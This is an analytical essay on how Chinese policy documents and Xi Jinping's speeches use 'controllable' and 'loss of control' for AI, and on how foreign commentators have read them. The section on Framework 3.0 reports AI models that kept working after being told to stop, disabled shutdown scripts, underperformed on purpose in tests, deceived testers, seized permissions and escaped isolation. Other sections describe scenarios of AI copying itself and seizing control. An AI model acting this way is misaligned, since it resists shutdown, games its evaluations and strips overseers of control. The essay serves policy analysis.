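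安全可控 also remains a trade issue. The US trade office's 2026 report on intellectual property again lists "secure and controllable" policies on information technology among its concerns, according to China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026). But Chinese financial regulators have changed how they make such rules. The trade associations had asked for a public consultation in 2015. In July 2026, the regulators published two drafts on cybersecurity in finance, one specifically for banks and insurers, and gave the public about a month to comment on each, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026).

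### Safe, reliable and controllable AI

Officials had therefore been arguing about "controllable" computers for several years when they began to call for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable and controllable". In that formula, 可控 could mean that the AI is domestic, that the state supervises it, or that it obeys its operator. The surrounding text usually makes one or two of these meanings more likely.

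In its 2017 plan, the State Council warned that AI might change employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It then called for prevention and guidance to ensure AI's 安全、可靠、可控发展, its "safe, reliable and controllable development". Here "controllable" describes the development of AI, and the state is obviously the controller. This is clearer in a later passage, where the State Council calls for keeping AI's development 规制在安全可控范围内, "regulated within a safe and controllable range", while watching its effects on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The State Council also worried about China's lag in chips and core algorithms, but discussed that separately.

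Xi repeated the formula at a Politburo study session on AI on 31 October 2018. He told officials to assess and prevent AI's potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is 安全、可靠、可控. He left out the word "development", so AI itself now had to be controllable. He used different words for domestic supply elsewhere in the speech, saying that the key core technologies of AI must be 牢牢掌握在自己手里, "firmly in our own hands".

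In June 2019 a national expert committee published *Governance Principles for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. The preamble has 安全可靠可控, while the accompanying announcement has 安全可控可靠, with the last two adjectives reversed, which suggests that the phrase is not a strict set formula. One of the eight principles is called 安全可控, the phrase from the bank rules. Under this principle, AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and gradually become easier to audit, supervise and trace, but there is no requirement about who makes them.

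The same committee's ethical norms of September 2021 go further in requiring AI to obey people. Under the heading 确保可控可信, "ensure controllability and trustworthiness", the committee gave people the right to decline an AI service, and to leave an interaction or stop an AI system at any time. The sentence ends with 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI is always under human control". In context, this phrase concludes a list of things an ordinary user should be able to do. Foreign readers may take it for a warning about machines that escape human control, and it is broad enough to cover that case too.

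The phrase "always under human control" appears again in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023. This time the duty falls on developers, who should also make AI explainable, predictable and open to audit. The Initiative calls for common standards to make AI more safe, reliable, controllable and fair. It addresses all countries, so "controllable" here can hardly mean that they should use Chinese AI. As in Xi's 2018 speech, a separate sentence deals with supply, condemning the malicious disruption of global AI supply chains.

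The government's November 2025 white paper on arms control applied the formula to weapons. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, it called for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications", human control of weapon systems, and mechanisms to check quality and respond to risks. A controllable weapon in this sense does only what its commander orders, and the state is responsible for making sure that it does.

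| Text | Domestic | Supervised by the state | Obedient to its operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 development plan | A concern elsewhere in the plan | Best fit | Possible |
| Xi's 2018 speech | Expressed in other words | Best fit | Possible |
| 2019 principles | No support | Good fit | Good fit |
| 2021 ethical norms | No support | Possible | Best fit; the operator may be an ordinary user |
| 2023 Initiative | Makes no sense | Good fit | Best fit |
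| 2025 white paper | No support | Good fit | Best fit |

Over these eight years, the emphasis moved from the state's control over an industry to people's control over a machine. The change had little to do with who was in charge of policy. Singer and Sheehan describe 2017 to early 2020 as a period of minimal regulation, and 2020 to late 2022 as one in which the Party reasserted its power over technology companies. The committee published its list of users' rights in the middle of that crackdown. An official's use of a formula about "controllable" AI is therefore a poor guide to how tightly the state is regulating AI companies.

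The formula is also not evidence that its users feared a runaway AI. Xi had used it for more than seven years before July 2026, when he made what DigiChina's *Forum* calls his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

### The Economist's gloss

*Technological trade-offs* (2026), published in *The Economist* on 17 April, discusses why China's government worries about AI. It reports that Xi insisted in 2017 on keeping AI "controllable", and explains the word as "produced domestically under the authority of the government". This definition supports the article's wider claim that China paid little attention to the possibility of a robot takeover until recently.

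The article's date of 2017 is doubtful. The State Council's plan used the AI formula that year, but Xi's best-known use of it came in his October 2018 speech. The article does not name the occasion, so Xi may have made some other remark in 2017, but it seems more likely that the article merged the plan with the speech.

There is a reasonable case for the gloss. By 2017 foreign companies had spent years fighting rules in which "controllable" technology often meant Chinese technology. In 2016 Xi had put "domestic" directly in front of 自主可控. Both the 2017 plan and the 2018 speech were largely about catching up with the United States, and a leader with that aim would not have been content with AI that worked as intended if an American company could switch it off. The gloss also rightly includes the government's authority, since the plan refers to regulating AI's development.

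The evidence against reading 可控 as "produced domestically" is stronger. In the 2018 speech, Xi used 可控 in a sentence about preventing risks, and dealt with domestic technology elsewhere. He made the distinction more clearly on 25 April 2025, at another Politburo study session on AI. To reduce dependence on foreign chips and software, he called for 自主可控 hardware and software systems. He then turned to laws, ethical rules, risk warnings and emergency responses, which were to ensure that AI is 安全、可靠、可控. If 可控 alone had meant "produced domestically", he would not have needed 自主 in the first passage and would have had little reason to repeat the point in the second. The later documents also use the formula where a reference to domestic production would be irrelevant or, in the 2023 Initiative, absurd.

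The Economist described a real Chinese use of "controllable" but probably misapplied it to Xi's 2018 remark. A fair paraphrase of the remark would be that the state must keep the risks of AI within bounds, which would include keeping machines obedient. Domestic production might also be necessary, if officials think they cannot supervise a model that a foreign company runs, but that would not make it what "controllable" means in the remark.

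The formula as a whole doesn't have to be read in a single sense. It is useful to officials partly because it is broad enough for a chip planner, a censor and a safety engineer to endorse it and go on with their own work. A reader can still rule out some senses in a particular sentence, as with the 2023 Initiative. The article's wider claim may also still be true despite the correction, since a government can supervise an industry closely without giving much thought to machines that resist human control.

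### "Secure" or "safe"

安全 (ānquán) covers both security and safety. In English, "secure" usually implies protection against hostile people, such as spies and hackers, while "safe" also covers accidents and faults. The translation therefore affects how readers understand "controllable". Control sounds like power over suppliers and data in "secure and controllable", but more like the ability to stop a system in "safe and controllable".

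Translators generally rendered 安全 as "secure" in the bank rules, and often render it as "safe" in AI texts. English readers can therefore mistake 安全可控 for two separate policies, one about trade and the other about how AI behaves, while a Chinese official sees the same four characters in both. The official English version of the 2023 Initiative can cause the opposite confusion, because "secure, reliable, controllable" sounds like a procurement rule although the text is about keeping AI under human control.

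Some English reports leave out "controllable" altogether. Out-Law News, a legal news service, reported in 2015 that the bank rules would have required "secure and reliable" equipment. Its readers would have had trouble seeing why foreign companies objected, since most vendors would say their equipment already met that description.

The threats a writer mentions are a better guide to the meaning than either English word. If the writer mentions back doors, foreign suppliers or stolen data, "secure" is the better translation, and 可控 probably concerns who holds the technology. If the writer mentions faults, unpredictable output or an emergency stop, "safe" is better, and 可控 probably concerns what the machine does. Many AI passages mention both kinds of threat. If a hacker takes over a delivery robot and drives it into a crowd, the robot is both insecure and unsafe, and a Chinese writer can call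 it 不安全 without choosing between the two meanings.

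## Which senses appear in China's AI safety frameworks

TC260 has published an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Most of the language about control concerns faulty systems, filtered output or supervised trials, but each edition also has at least one passage about AI escaping human control. In the Chinese text of versions 2.0 and 3.0, the plainest of these passages use 脱离人类控制 (tuōlí rénlèi kòngzhì), "break away from human control", so a reader who searches only for 失控 will miss them.

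According to the official notice in Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026), TC260 published version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and one of the regulator's technical centres. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credited the framework less precisely to "the Chinese government".

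The framework is only guidance, but regulators can measure companies against it, according to Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law. Wen called it a 标尺 (biāochǐ), or "yardstick", in a state television interview published in Hangzhou Net's *News 1+1: AI Safety Governance Upgraded Again* (2026). The framework also leads to technical standards. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out that TC260 had drafted a system of standards four months after the first edition. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had already taken effect.

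The committee issues an English version with the Chinese. The passages Sheehan and Singer quote from the official English version of 2.0 match the English in the Tsinghua CISS glossary word for word, so the glossary's loose translations, such as "uncontrolled risks" for 失控风险, probably came from TC260's translators rather than the institute.

### The 2024 baseline

None of the four principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) is about loss of control. The English text uses the phrase in a sentence about AI in finance, energy, telecommunications and traffic, where it is listed with weaker performance and interruptions of service. The sentence gives improper use and outside attacks as the causes. This is the engineering sense of "loss of control", which could also apply to a car's braking system.

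The edition also already included the catastrophic scenario, under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". In one sentence, the committee warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. This was the last of three "ethical risks", after discrimination and AI's effect on traditional views of work, childbirth and education. The newsletter AI Safety in China credited the edition with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", a description that seems to fit the passages on weapons and cyberattacks better than this one.

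TC260 proposed only limited remedies for the ethical risks, which it addressed as a group. It told developers to filter data, check outputs for discrimination, and give AI in government, critical infrastructure and similar fields good emergency controls. Users in those fields were to ensure that AI products "remain subject to human control", an instruction that comes between advice on encryption and advice on keeping people involved in decisions. They also had to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. None of these measures was written with a machine that resists human control in mind. TC260 used "controllable" in an even milder sense, telling developers to keep "value and ethical risks" controllable and users to audit the controllability of their systems.

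### The uses in 2.0 and 3.0

The table sorts the main uses by the four questions. The uses from 3.0 come from its principles, its section headings and the first part of its list of risks. English in quotation marks is the official wording, and the rest is a literal translation.

| Edition and phrase | English | What is out of control, and who should control it? | What harm follows, and can control be regained? | Sense |
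|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0: 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" | Knowledge; developers and governments | Attacks by extremists; hard to undo once the knowledge has spread | Misuse by people |
| 2.0: 脱离人类控制 | "loss of human control" | A self-aware AI; humanity | AI competes with humans for control; recovery not discussed in the clause | Catastrophic |
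| 2.0: 失控风险 | "uncontrolled risks" | AI, and perhaps weapons knowledge; humanity | A threat to human survival; recovery not discussed | Catastrophic, perhaps including misuse |
| 2.0: 人工智能失控事件 | "incidents where AI loses control" | An AI system; whoever runs or monitors it | Unspecified; emergency response can stop it growing | Mostly ordinary |
| 2.0: 生成内容的可控性 | "controllability" of generated content | A model's output; its provider | Leaked data, unwanted text; filters can block it | Ordinary (engineering) |
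| 3.0: 风险可控的制度机制 | Risk-controllable institutional mechanisms | The risks of trying new products; regulators | Limited failures, which regulators expect to correct | Ordinary (administrative) |
| 3.0: 可控的沙箱监管环境 | "controllable AI regulatory sandbox mechanism" | The trial; regulators | As above | Ordinary (administrative) |
| 3.0: 单体失控 | A single unit out of control | One robot or vehicle; its operator | Chain accidents; yes, though perhaps after damage | Ordinary (engineering) |
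| 3.0: 智能体行为失控 | Agents' behaviour out of control | An AI agent; developers and users | Unspecified in the clause | Ordinary, but could grow |
| 3.0: 操作可控性、可中断性 | Operational controllability and interruptibility | A model; its operator | Failed safeguards; recovery is what is in doubt | Engineering, on the border of catastrophic |
| 3.0: 脱离人类控制 | Breaking away from human control | AI; humanity | Unspecified in the clause | Catastrophic |

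A few set phrases don't fit any row. For example, Xinhua's notice gives "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability" (强化风险意识、确保安全可控) as the guiding principle of 3.0. Readers can't use it to answer any of the four questions or to infer what the drafters feared.

### Weapons, self-awareness and "uncontrolled risks"

In the weapons clause of 2.0, the risk begins with training data that contain basic theory about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model look up documents before it answers, makes that knowledge easier to use. Extremists could then design and build weapons, and existing controls would fail. The official English, as Tsinghua CISS prints it, mistakenly has "without insufficient management", which reverses the condition for this to happen.

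The committee had described the same danger in 2024 as "misuse of dual-use items and technologies" (those with both civilian and military uses). Only the 2025 edition classifies it as loss of control. An analyst who compares how often the two editions mention "loss of control" will therefore count this change of label along with any growth in concern.

The self-awareness clause is the most dramatic passage in version 2.0. It closely follows the 2024 scenario but begins with a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. The clause counts as catastrophic, even though it doesn't mention extinction or injury, because humanity itself could lose control and no higher authority would be left to correct the failure.

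The description of the scenario starts with 不排除 (bù páichú), "it cannot be ruled out". The official English version has only "may", while *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily report, keeps the caution with "cannot be excluded". A writer who uses 不排除 leaves a possibility open without saying how likely it is.

This time TC260 proposed a remedy. Sheehan and Singer report that it recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A new appendix on trustworthy AI also called for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. An off switch is a sensible precaution early in the scenario, but it would be much less useful against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. TC260 may have hoped to stop a system before that point.

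失控风险, in principle 1.5, is harder to translate. 失控 comes directly before 风险, "risk", with no particle to show how they are related. On the pattern of 火灾风险, "fire risk", it means a risk that control will be lost. On the pattern of 失控车辆, "out-of-control vehicle", it means a risk that is itself out of control. English readers have had at least three versions of the phrase:

- "Uncontrolled risks", in the official translation, suggests dangers that nobody is managing at present.
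- "Uncontrollable risks", in Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), suggests dangers that nobody could manage.
- "Runaway risks", in Jiang, suggests dangers that grow by themselves.

The phrase probably means "risks of losing control" here, because the principle is headed "prevent loss of control" and the sentence ends by requiring that AI always remain under human control. TC260's translators also used "risk of loss of control" for almost the same compound elsewhere in 2.0.

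It is less certain what must be controlled. The committee calls for international agreement on 失控风险 in the same passage in which it asks for limits on the use of AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer of 2.0, also links the two. In a sentence translated by Sheehan and Singer, his examples of existential risk are people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving behaviour that nobody can control. So the words about human survival in principle 1.5 are meant seriously, but they may cover terrorists using AI as well as AI that acts beyond human control.

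### Wang's reading and Carnegie's

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote a commentary on 2.0 for the Cyberspace Administration's website. According to Jiang, Wang called the edition a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. Wang says the edition aims to hold one "bottom line" that protects state security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

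An English-speaking AI researcher would probably discuss human survival separately from social stability and national security. A deepfake that starts a riot threatens social stability, and stolen model weights might threaten national security, but neither endangers the species. Wang puts all three aims above one bottom line, as if a single system of governance could protect them together. For a Chinese official trained to stop small risks from evolving into big ones, the list is natural, and it gives no reason to think Wang meant survival figuratively.

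The "major leap" is an exaggeration. The 2024 edition already told some users to keep AI under human control and mentioned the possibility of AI seizing control. The 2025 edition raised the idea from a clause near the end of the risk list to one of five principles and added the appendix. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the change more modestly, as a move from a "declaration" to an "instruction manual".

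SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the "derivative risks" category, for wider effects on society and the environment, first appeared in 2.0. Geopolitechs is therefore wrong to list self-awareness among the derivative risks of 1.0. Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", which depend on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is.

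Sheehan and Singer treat the weapons clause and loss of human control together, as a deeper discussion of catastrophic risks. That is reasonable if "catastrophic" refers to the size of the harm, but it doesn't mean that both clauses are about AI acting by itself. Sheehan and Singer also doubt that these risks are the top priority. The document covers nearly thirty risks, and controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far.

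They think TC260 wrote chiefly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. Its work had already led to domestic standards, and it released version 2.0 during China's own Cybersecurity Week instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly. If they are right, the talk of human survival is harder to dismiss as diplomacy, because its main readers were people who might have to act on it.

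They write that the document reflects a fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". If AI escaped all human control, the Party would lose control too, but AI can also escape the Party's control while remaining under human control, as with a chatbot that a foreign company runs for Chinese dissidents. The clauses quoted from 2.0 name humans (人类) as the ones who should hold control. A reader may well suspect that officials also have the Party in mind, but that is an inference from Chinese politics, not from the wording.

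### Sandboxes, robots and agents in 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) places "risk-controllable" mechanisms under its first principle, which encourages innovation. Its example is the regulatory sandbox, in which regulators let companies try a new product under supervision before the usual rules apply in full. The sandbox is meant to leave room for 容错纠错, "tolerating and correcting errors". Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies explained it in the same terms in CNR's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026). Here 可控 is a reason to permit something, since an official can approve an experiment because its failures will stay small.

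A later heading calls for a "flexible, dynamic, and controllable AI regulatory sandbox mechanism". In English, "controllable" seems to modify "AI", but in Chinese it describes the sandbox, a regulatory environment that gives companies more freedom. TC260 also uses 沙箱 ("sandbox") for the sealed-off computing environment that restricts what a model can do while engineers test it.

单体失控, "a single unit out of control", appears in a clause about robots and vehicles that work in groups, such as in automated warehouses, drone swarms and production lines. One unit fails, the failure spreads, and the whole group falls into disorder or stops. The committee lists it beside flawed coordination protocols, hostile nodes and group behaviour that nobody designed. As with a battery cell in thermal runaway, engineers have to keep one failure from spreading to neighbouring units. The clause ends with a single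 unit's risk growing into a "systemic" one, which here means a risk to the whole warehouse or fleet, though the word sounds alarming.

The emphasis on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software, is new. Wen told state television that since late 2025 models had moved from answering questions to performing tasks, and that what they did online now affected the physical world. The prominent risk in principle 1.5 is 智能体行为失控, agents' behaviour going out of control. In Li Qiang's glossary, which took the term from a 2025 white paper, 行为失控 describes an agent that leaves its preset track, so it would include an agent that deletes the wrong folder.

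Framework 3.0 also describes more serious behaviour. Under the heading 行为偏离预期 ("behaviour departs from expectations"), TC260 warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities and refuse instructions. A boxed note cites industry reports of cases, without naming companies. In these reports, some models kept working after a user told them to stop, and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse. Others broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems to try to raise their test scores.

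It concludes that such behaviour challenges AI's 操作可控性 (cāozuò kěkòngxìng), "operational controllability", and 可中断性 (kězhōngduànxìng), "interruptibility". These are partly routine engineering terms, meaning that the machine should obey or stop when an operator gives a command. In the boxed cases, however, the system itself defeats the control, whereas a car whose brakes fail has not disconnected them to finish the journey. The damage was limited because the people running the tests could shut down the machines by other means or clean up afterwards. But researchers worry about the same mechanism in the catastrophic case, which is why this row of the table is on the border.

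A similar clause, on agents that attack computer networks, describes loss of control without using the term. An agent pursuing a legitimate task may overstep its rules, "spontaneously" (自发) form an intention to attack, and carry the attack out, which in severe cases could cause widespread incidents without warning.

In the introduction to the list of risks, the committee describes AI's impact on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, then adds that "derivative" risks such as AI breaking away from human control 甚至可能出现 ("may even appear"). English readers could easily underrate this category because the official table of contents translates 衍生安全风险 as "secondary safety risks" in one heading and "derivative safety risks" in another. "Secondary" can suggest that the risks matter less, but the Chinese term means that they arise from AI's effects on the world rather than from the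 technology itself.

In its clause on supply chains, TC260 accuses "certain countries" of using export controls to cut off chips, software and services. It does not call for "controllable" technology there, although a reader of Chinese technology policy would expect the word, in the sense of not depending on foreign suppliers.

### Principle 1.5 in both editions

Principle 1.5 has the same Chinese heading in 2.0 and 3.0, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, preventing loss of control"), and ends with the same requirement, but the text in between is almost entirely new in 3.0.

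| | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development | "Prominent" risks such as agents' behaviour going out of control; also abuse and malicious use |
| Method | Principles for trustworthy AI, covering technical protection, value alignment and joint governance | Laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response |
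| International aim | None named | Consensus on governance; trustworthy use of AI worldwide |
| Final requirement | AI always under human control | AI always under human control |

In a year, the paragraph under this heading changed its subject from the survival of the species to the misconduct of software agents. These two versions alone don't show that China's specialists have narrowed their concerns. TC260 revises this technical text every year, so one altered sentence means less than it would in a document by the Party leadership, where such a change under an unchanged heading would deserve close study.

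Another explanation is bureaucratic. The new list of methods closely resembles the one that Xi gave the Politburo in April 2025. Officials have to check policy documents against Xi's speeches, so the drafters may have added his list and cut other words to make room. That would explain the new methods but not the new danger, which probably reflects a year in which AI agents misbehaved in public.

### Did the concern weaken?

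The rewritten principle is the best evidence that it did, and the publicity for 3.0 is further evidence. In CNR's report, an official from the regulator's technical centre discussed contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and testing safety guardrails, and nobody mentioned machines escaping human control. The day after the release, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology.

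The phrase about human survival that was removed from principle 1.5 seems to have moved to the first principle. In the 3.0 version of that principle, TC260 promises timely action against risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security and 人类生存发展 ("human survival and development"), an ascending order that looks much like Wang's list. The 2024 version mentioned only the first three, starting with national security, and Science and Technology Daily's summary of 2.0 gives the same three.

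The general statement above the principles also calls for research into shared guidelines on AI's 灾难性风险, "catastrophic risks", a term that doesn't appear in the English version of 1.0. The statement doesn't define the term, so it could include weapons as well as runaway machines. Counting the clause on breaking away from human control and a warning in the preface, 3.0 has at least four passages on dangers of this scale.

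The evidence that the concern became more concrete is even stronger. In the 2024 and 2025 versions, "autonomously acquiring external resources" was a step in a scenario about a future self-aware AI. Version 3.0 lists taking outside resources without permission among present-day model defects, a few lines below hallucination, with reported cases in a box beside it. The committee also gave agents an appendix of about nine pages in the Chinese text, compared with two for the principles of trustworthy AI. The concern therefore spread and became more concrete, and it weakened only in the paragraph that foreign readers are most likely to compare.

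Describing a danger in concrete terms can also make it look ordinary. A company can limit an agent's permissions, keep logs and rehearse an emergency stop, and an inspector can check that it has done so, but these steps don't show what would happen if a much more capable system resisted being stopped.

The committee's confidence about the distant scenario has hardly changed: "there is a risk" in 2024, "cannot be ruled out" in 2025, "may even appear" in 2026. In the preface of 3.0, TC260 is firmer about how AI might get there, writing that AI 已显现出 ("has already shown") a self-accelerating trend in which models improve themselves recursively. It then asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and 掌控 (having something in hand). The English summary printed with the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) uses the weaker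 wording "may show" for the self-accelerating trend.

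## When ordinary-risk language is read as fear of catastrophe

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the faster AI advances, the more promptly the world must improve 防范失控的措施 (fángfàn shīkòng de cuòshī), "measures to guard against loss of control". Later that month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, cited the speech as a warning that AI "could escape human control". Xi's sentence is weaker evidence that he believes this than MIRI's introduction suggested, though he may well believe it.

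### The sentence and its surroundings

Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, made four proposals, on open innovation, security, respect for different civilisations and global governance. Most of what he said about danger is in the second, headed 强化风险意识，确保安全可控 ("strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability"). He said that AI should be a trusted tool for humanity and that countries should take seriously its 内生和衍生风险 ("inherent and secondary risks" in the official English). He called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to strengthen security, prevent abuse and malicious use, and "ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). In the next sentence he criticised countries that overstretch national security in AI and put their own security above that of others, presumably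 with the United States in mind.

He used 失控 only once, near the end, after an ancient saying about adapting to circumstances. In the official English version, he said that with AI "advancing at a staggering speed", the world must direct its development towards good, make oversight precise and effective, and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

The Chinese is slightly calmer. 一日千里, "a thousand li a day", is a stock phrase for fast progress and usually a compliment, whereas people can also be staggered by bad news. 完善, "refine" or "improve", implies that some measures already exist. 防范, "forestall" or "guard against", is the verb officials routinely use for financial and political risks. 失控 has no subject here. The obvious candidate is AI, but grammatically it could also be the development of AI or its use by criminals.

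### MIRI's two introductions

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists to show that China wants to cooperate on AI. In the July version, MIRI wrote that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control" and then quoted the speech. In its 13 October update, MIRI removed "that AI could escape human control" and kept only "warned" before the same quotations.

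The July wording is partly defensible. Saying that AI must always be under human control presumably implies a danger that it might not be, just as asking for fire precautions implies that a fire could happen. But "escape" makes AI the one that acts, as TC260's phrase 脱离人类控制 ("break away from human control") does in Chinese. Xi did not use that phrase, and 失控 need not imply an escape.

MIRI's quotation also leaves out the two items between the speed of AI and loss of control. Xi's sentence uses the pattern 越……越 ("the more… the more") to connect AI's speed to all three items, so the cut doesn't distort his reasoning. But it makes loss of control look like the main subject of the sentence, when Xi listed it third.

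The paraphrase hardly mattered to MIRI's broader claim about cooperation. Xi's call for a "consensus-based global governance framework" is strong evidence of a stated wish to cooperate, whatever he meant by 失控. In October MIRI also added a passage from Framework 3.0 to the memo, including its question about whether AI might develop beyond human foresight and control. This is far more explicit than Xi's vague sentence, though it comes from a standards committee rather than China's most powerful politician.

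### The deflationary argument

A sceptic could argue that foreign readers have inflated Xi's remark. The argument has three premises:

1. 失控 usually refers to a failure that some authority can prevent or correct.
2. Xi described no scenario in which AI escapes.
3. The measures he listed are those of ordinary emergency management.

The sceptic concludes from these that the sentence alone does not show that Xi fears catastrophe. It would take much more evidence to show that he has no such fear.

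**The usual meaning.** The first premise is true of Chinese political and technical writing in general, and Xi's closest earlier use of 失控 supports it. On 30 January 2026 he addressed a Politburo study session on future industries, including quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, robots with AI, and 6G. In the full text, he told officials to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and to look ahead to 技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用, "technology out of control, ethical lapses, data misuse". The list resembles the anti-corruption formula that includes 权力失控 (power out of control). Since Xi's warning covers hydrogen plants and brain implants as well as robots, 失控 here can hardly mean only that a machine seeks power.

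However, a word's usual meaning is a less reliable guide when the subject is AI. TC260's 2025 framework had already used 防范失控 in a heading above a paragraph on threats to human survival. If Xi's speechwriters took the phrase from there, they had reason to know that it could cover an extreme case. The ordinary sense is therefore still the more likely starting assumption for a speech on AI, but a less certain one than for a report on bank lending.

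**The missing scenario.** The second premise is also true. In the sentence on 失控, Xi answered almost none of the four questions. AI is probably what goes out of control, but he did not say who should control it, what harm would follow or whether anyone could regain control. The rest of the speech supplies one answer, that humans should hold control. Xi came closest to a scenario in his introduction, where he asked how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think (当机器开始思考). He immediately moved on to questions about algorithms in decision-making, ethics and the gap between rich and poor countries.

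But Xi's silence about catastrophe is weak evidence that he had small failures in mind. Heads of state rarely describe how a technology might fail when they open a conference, and Xi gave no example of a biased algorithm or a faulty robot either.

The third premise, about the measures, fits the text well. China's law on emergencies, which covers natural disasters, accidents, epidemics and public disorder, has separate chapters on preparation, on monitoring and warning, and on response. Xi's list of measures for AI follows much the same order, as did his list for future industries in January. Planning an emergency response also assumes that people will still be able to respond.

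This premise is an inference. The list and the word 失控 are in different parts of the speech, and Xi never said that the listed measures were the ones he wanted to improve to guard against loss of control. They probably were, since he named no others.

A larger problem is that people who fear a catastrophe also want monitoring and early warning. Epidemic control relies on both, whether the disease is mild or kills millions. A proposal that makes sense mainly when correction might fail, such as a ban on certain systems or an agreement to halt development, would be stronger evidence of such a fear, but Xi made none. In his first point he urged countries to encourage open source, although a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it for anyone to download. This is only modest evidence against an intense fear of runaway AI, because governments often pursue conflicting aims.

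MIRI had relied on a similar list in the April 2026 version of its memo, which quoted a 2024 article from *The Economist*. According to the article, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee in July 2024 had given the "clearest signal yet" that Xi took the "doomers" seriously. The article cited the official report, which listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters and called for the monitoring of AI safety. Listing AI with natural disasters shows that officials treat it as a public safety concern, but it is little evidence that they fear extinction. *The Economist* took the monitoring to refer to AI's "potential to endanger humans", but ordinary products such as delivery vans also have that potential. The July version of MIRI's memo no longer includes this entry.

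The sceptic's conclusion therefore holds. Two of the premises are true but prove less than they seem to, and the first gives a limited reason to prefer the ordinary sense.

### What changed from the earlier formulas

The best evidence for a more serious reading is the phrase "always under human control", elsewhere in the speech. It makes humanity the controller and allows no exceptions, so it would rule out an AI system that nobody could stop, along with many lesser failures. Chinese official texts had used the phrase since 2021, first about an ordinary user's right to switch a system off. Even when the stakes are enormous, "human control" does not have to involve an escaping machine. When Xi agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, the question was whether people or software would decide to use them.

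Xi's public wording on AI has nevertheless changed. The table compares the speech with two he gave to the Politburo. The text for April 2025 is the official summary in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025).

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI | Future industries | AI |
| Type of text | Official summary | Full speech | Full speech |
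| Measures | Laws, policies, norms and ethics; monitoring, warning, response | Monitoring, warning, response | Laws, monitoring, warning, response |
| Dangers | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" | Technology out of control, ethical lapses, data misuse | Inherent and secondary risks, abuse and malicious use, loss of control |
| Aim | AI that is safe, reliable and controllable | Industries that are both free to grow and well managed | AI always under human control |

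The measures Xi listed barely changed between April 2025 and July 2026, but the stated aim changed from 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable") to "always under human control". He also added the term 失控 ("out of control").

The table makes them look more conclusive than they are, because an official summary may leave out what a leader said. The summary of the January session, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), has only "guard against related risks" where the speech has 技术失控 ("technology out of control"). Outsiders could read the fuller wording after *Qiushi* printed the speech in its eleventh issue of 2026, under the title *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*. Only a summary of the April 2025 speech is available, so Xi may have mentioned loss of control then too, and the evidence establishes only a change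 in what the leadership chose to publish.

Xi still used the older formula in July. When discussing China's own policies, he again promised to make AI 安全、可靠、可控, in a sentence that repeats much of the April 2025 summary. He used "always under human control" in his advice to all countries, where it matched the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Part of the change in wording may therefore reflect a different audience.

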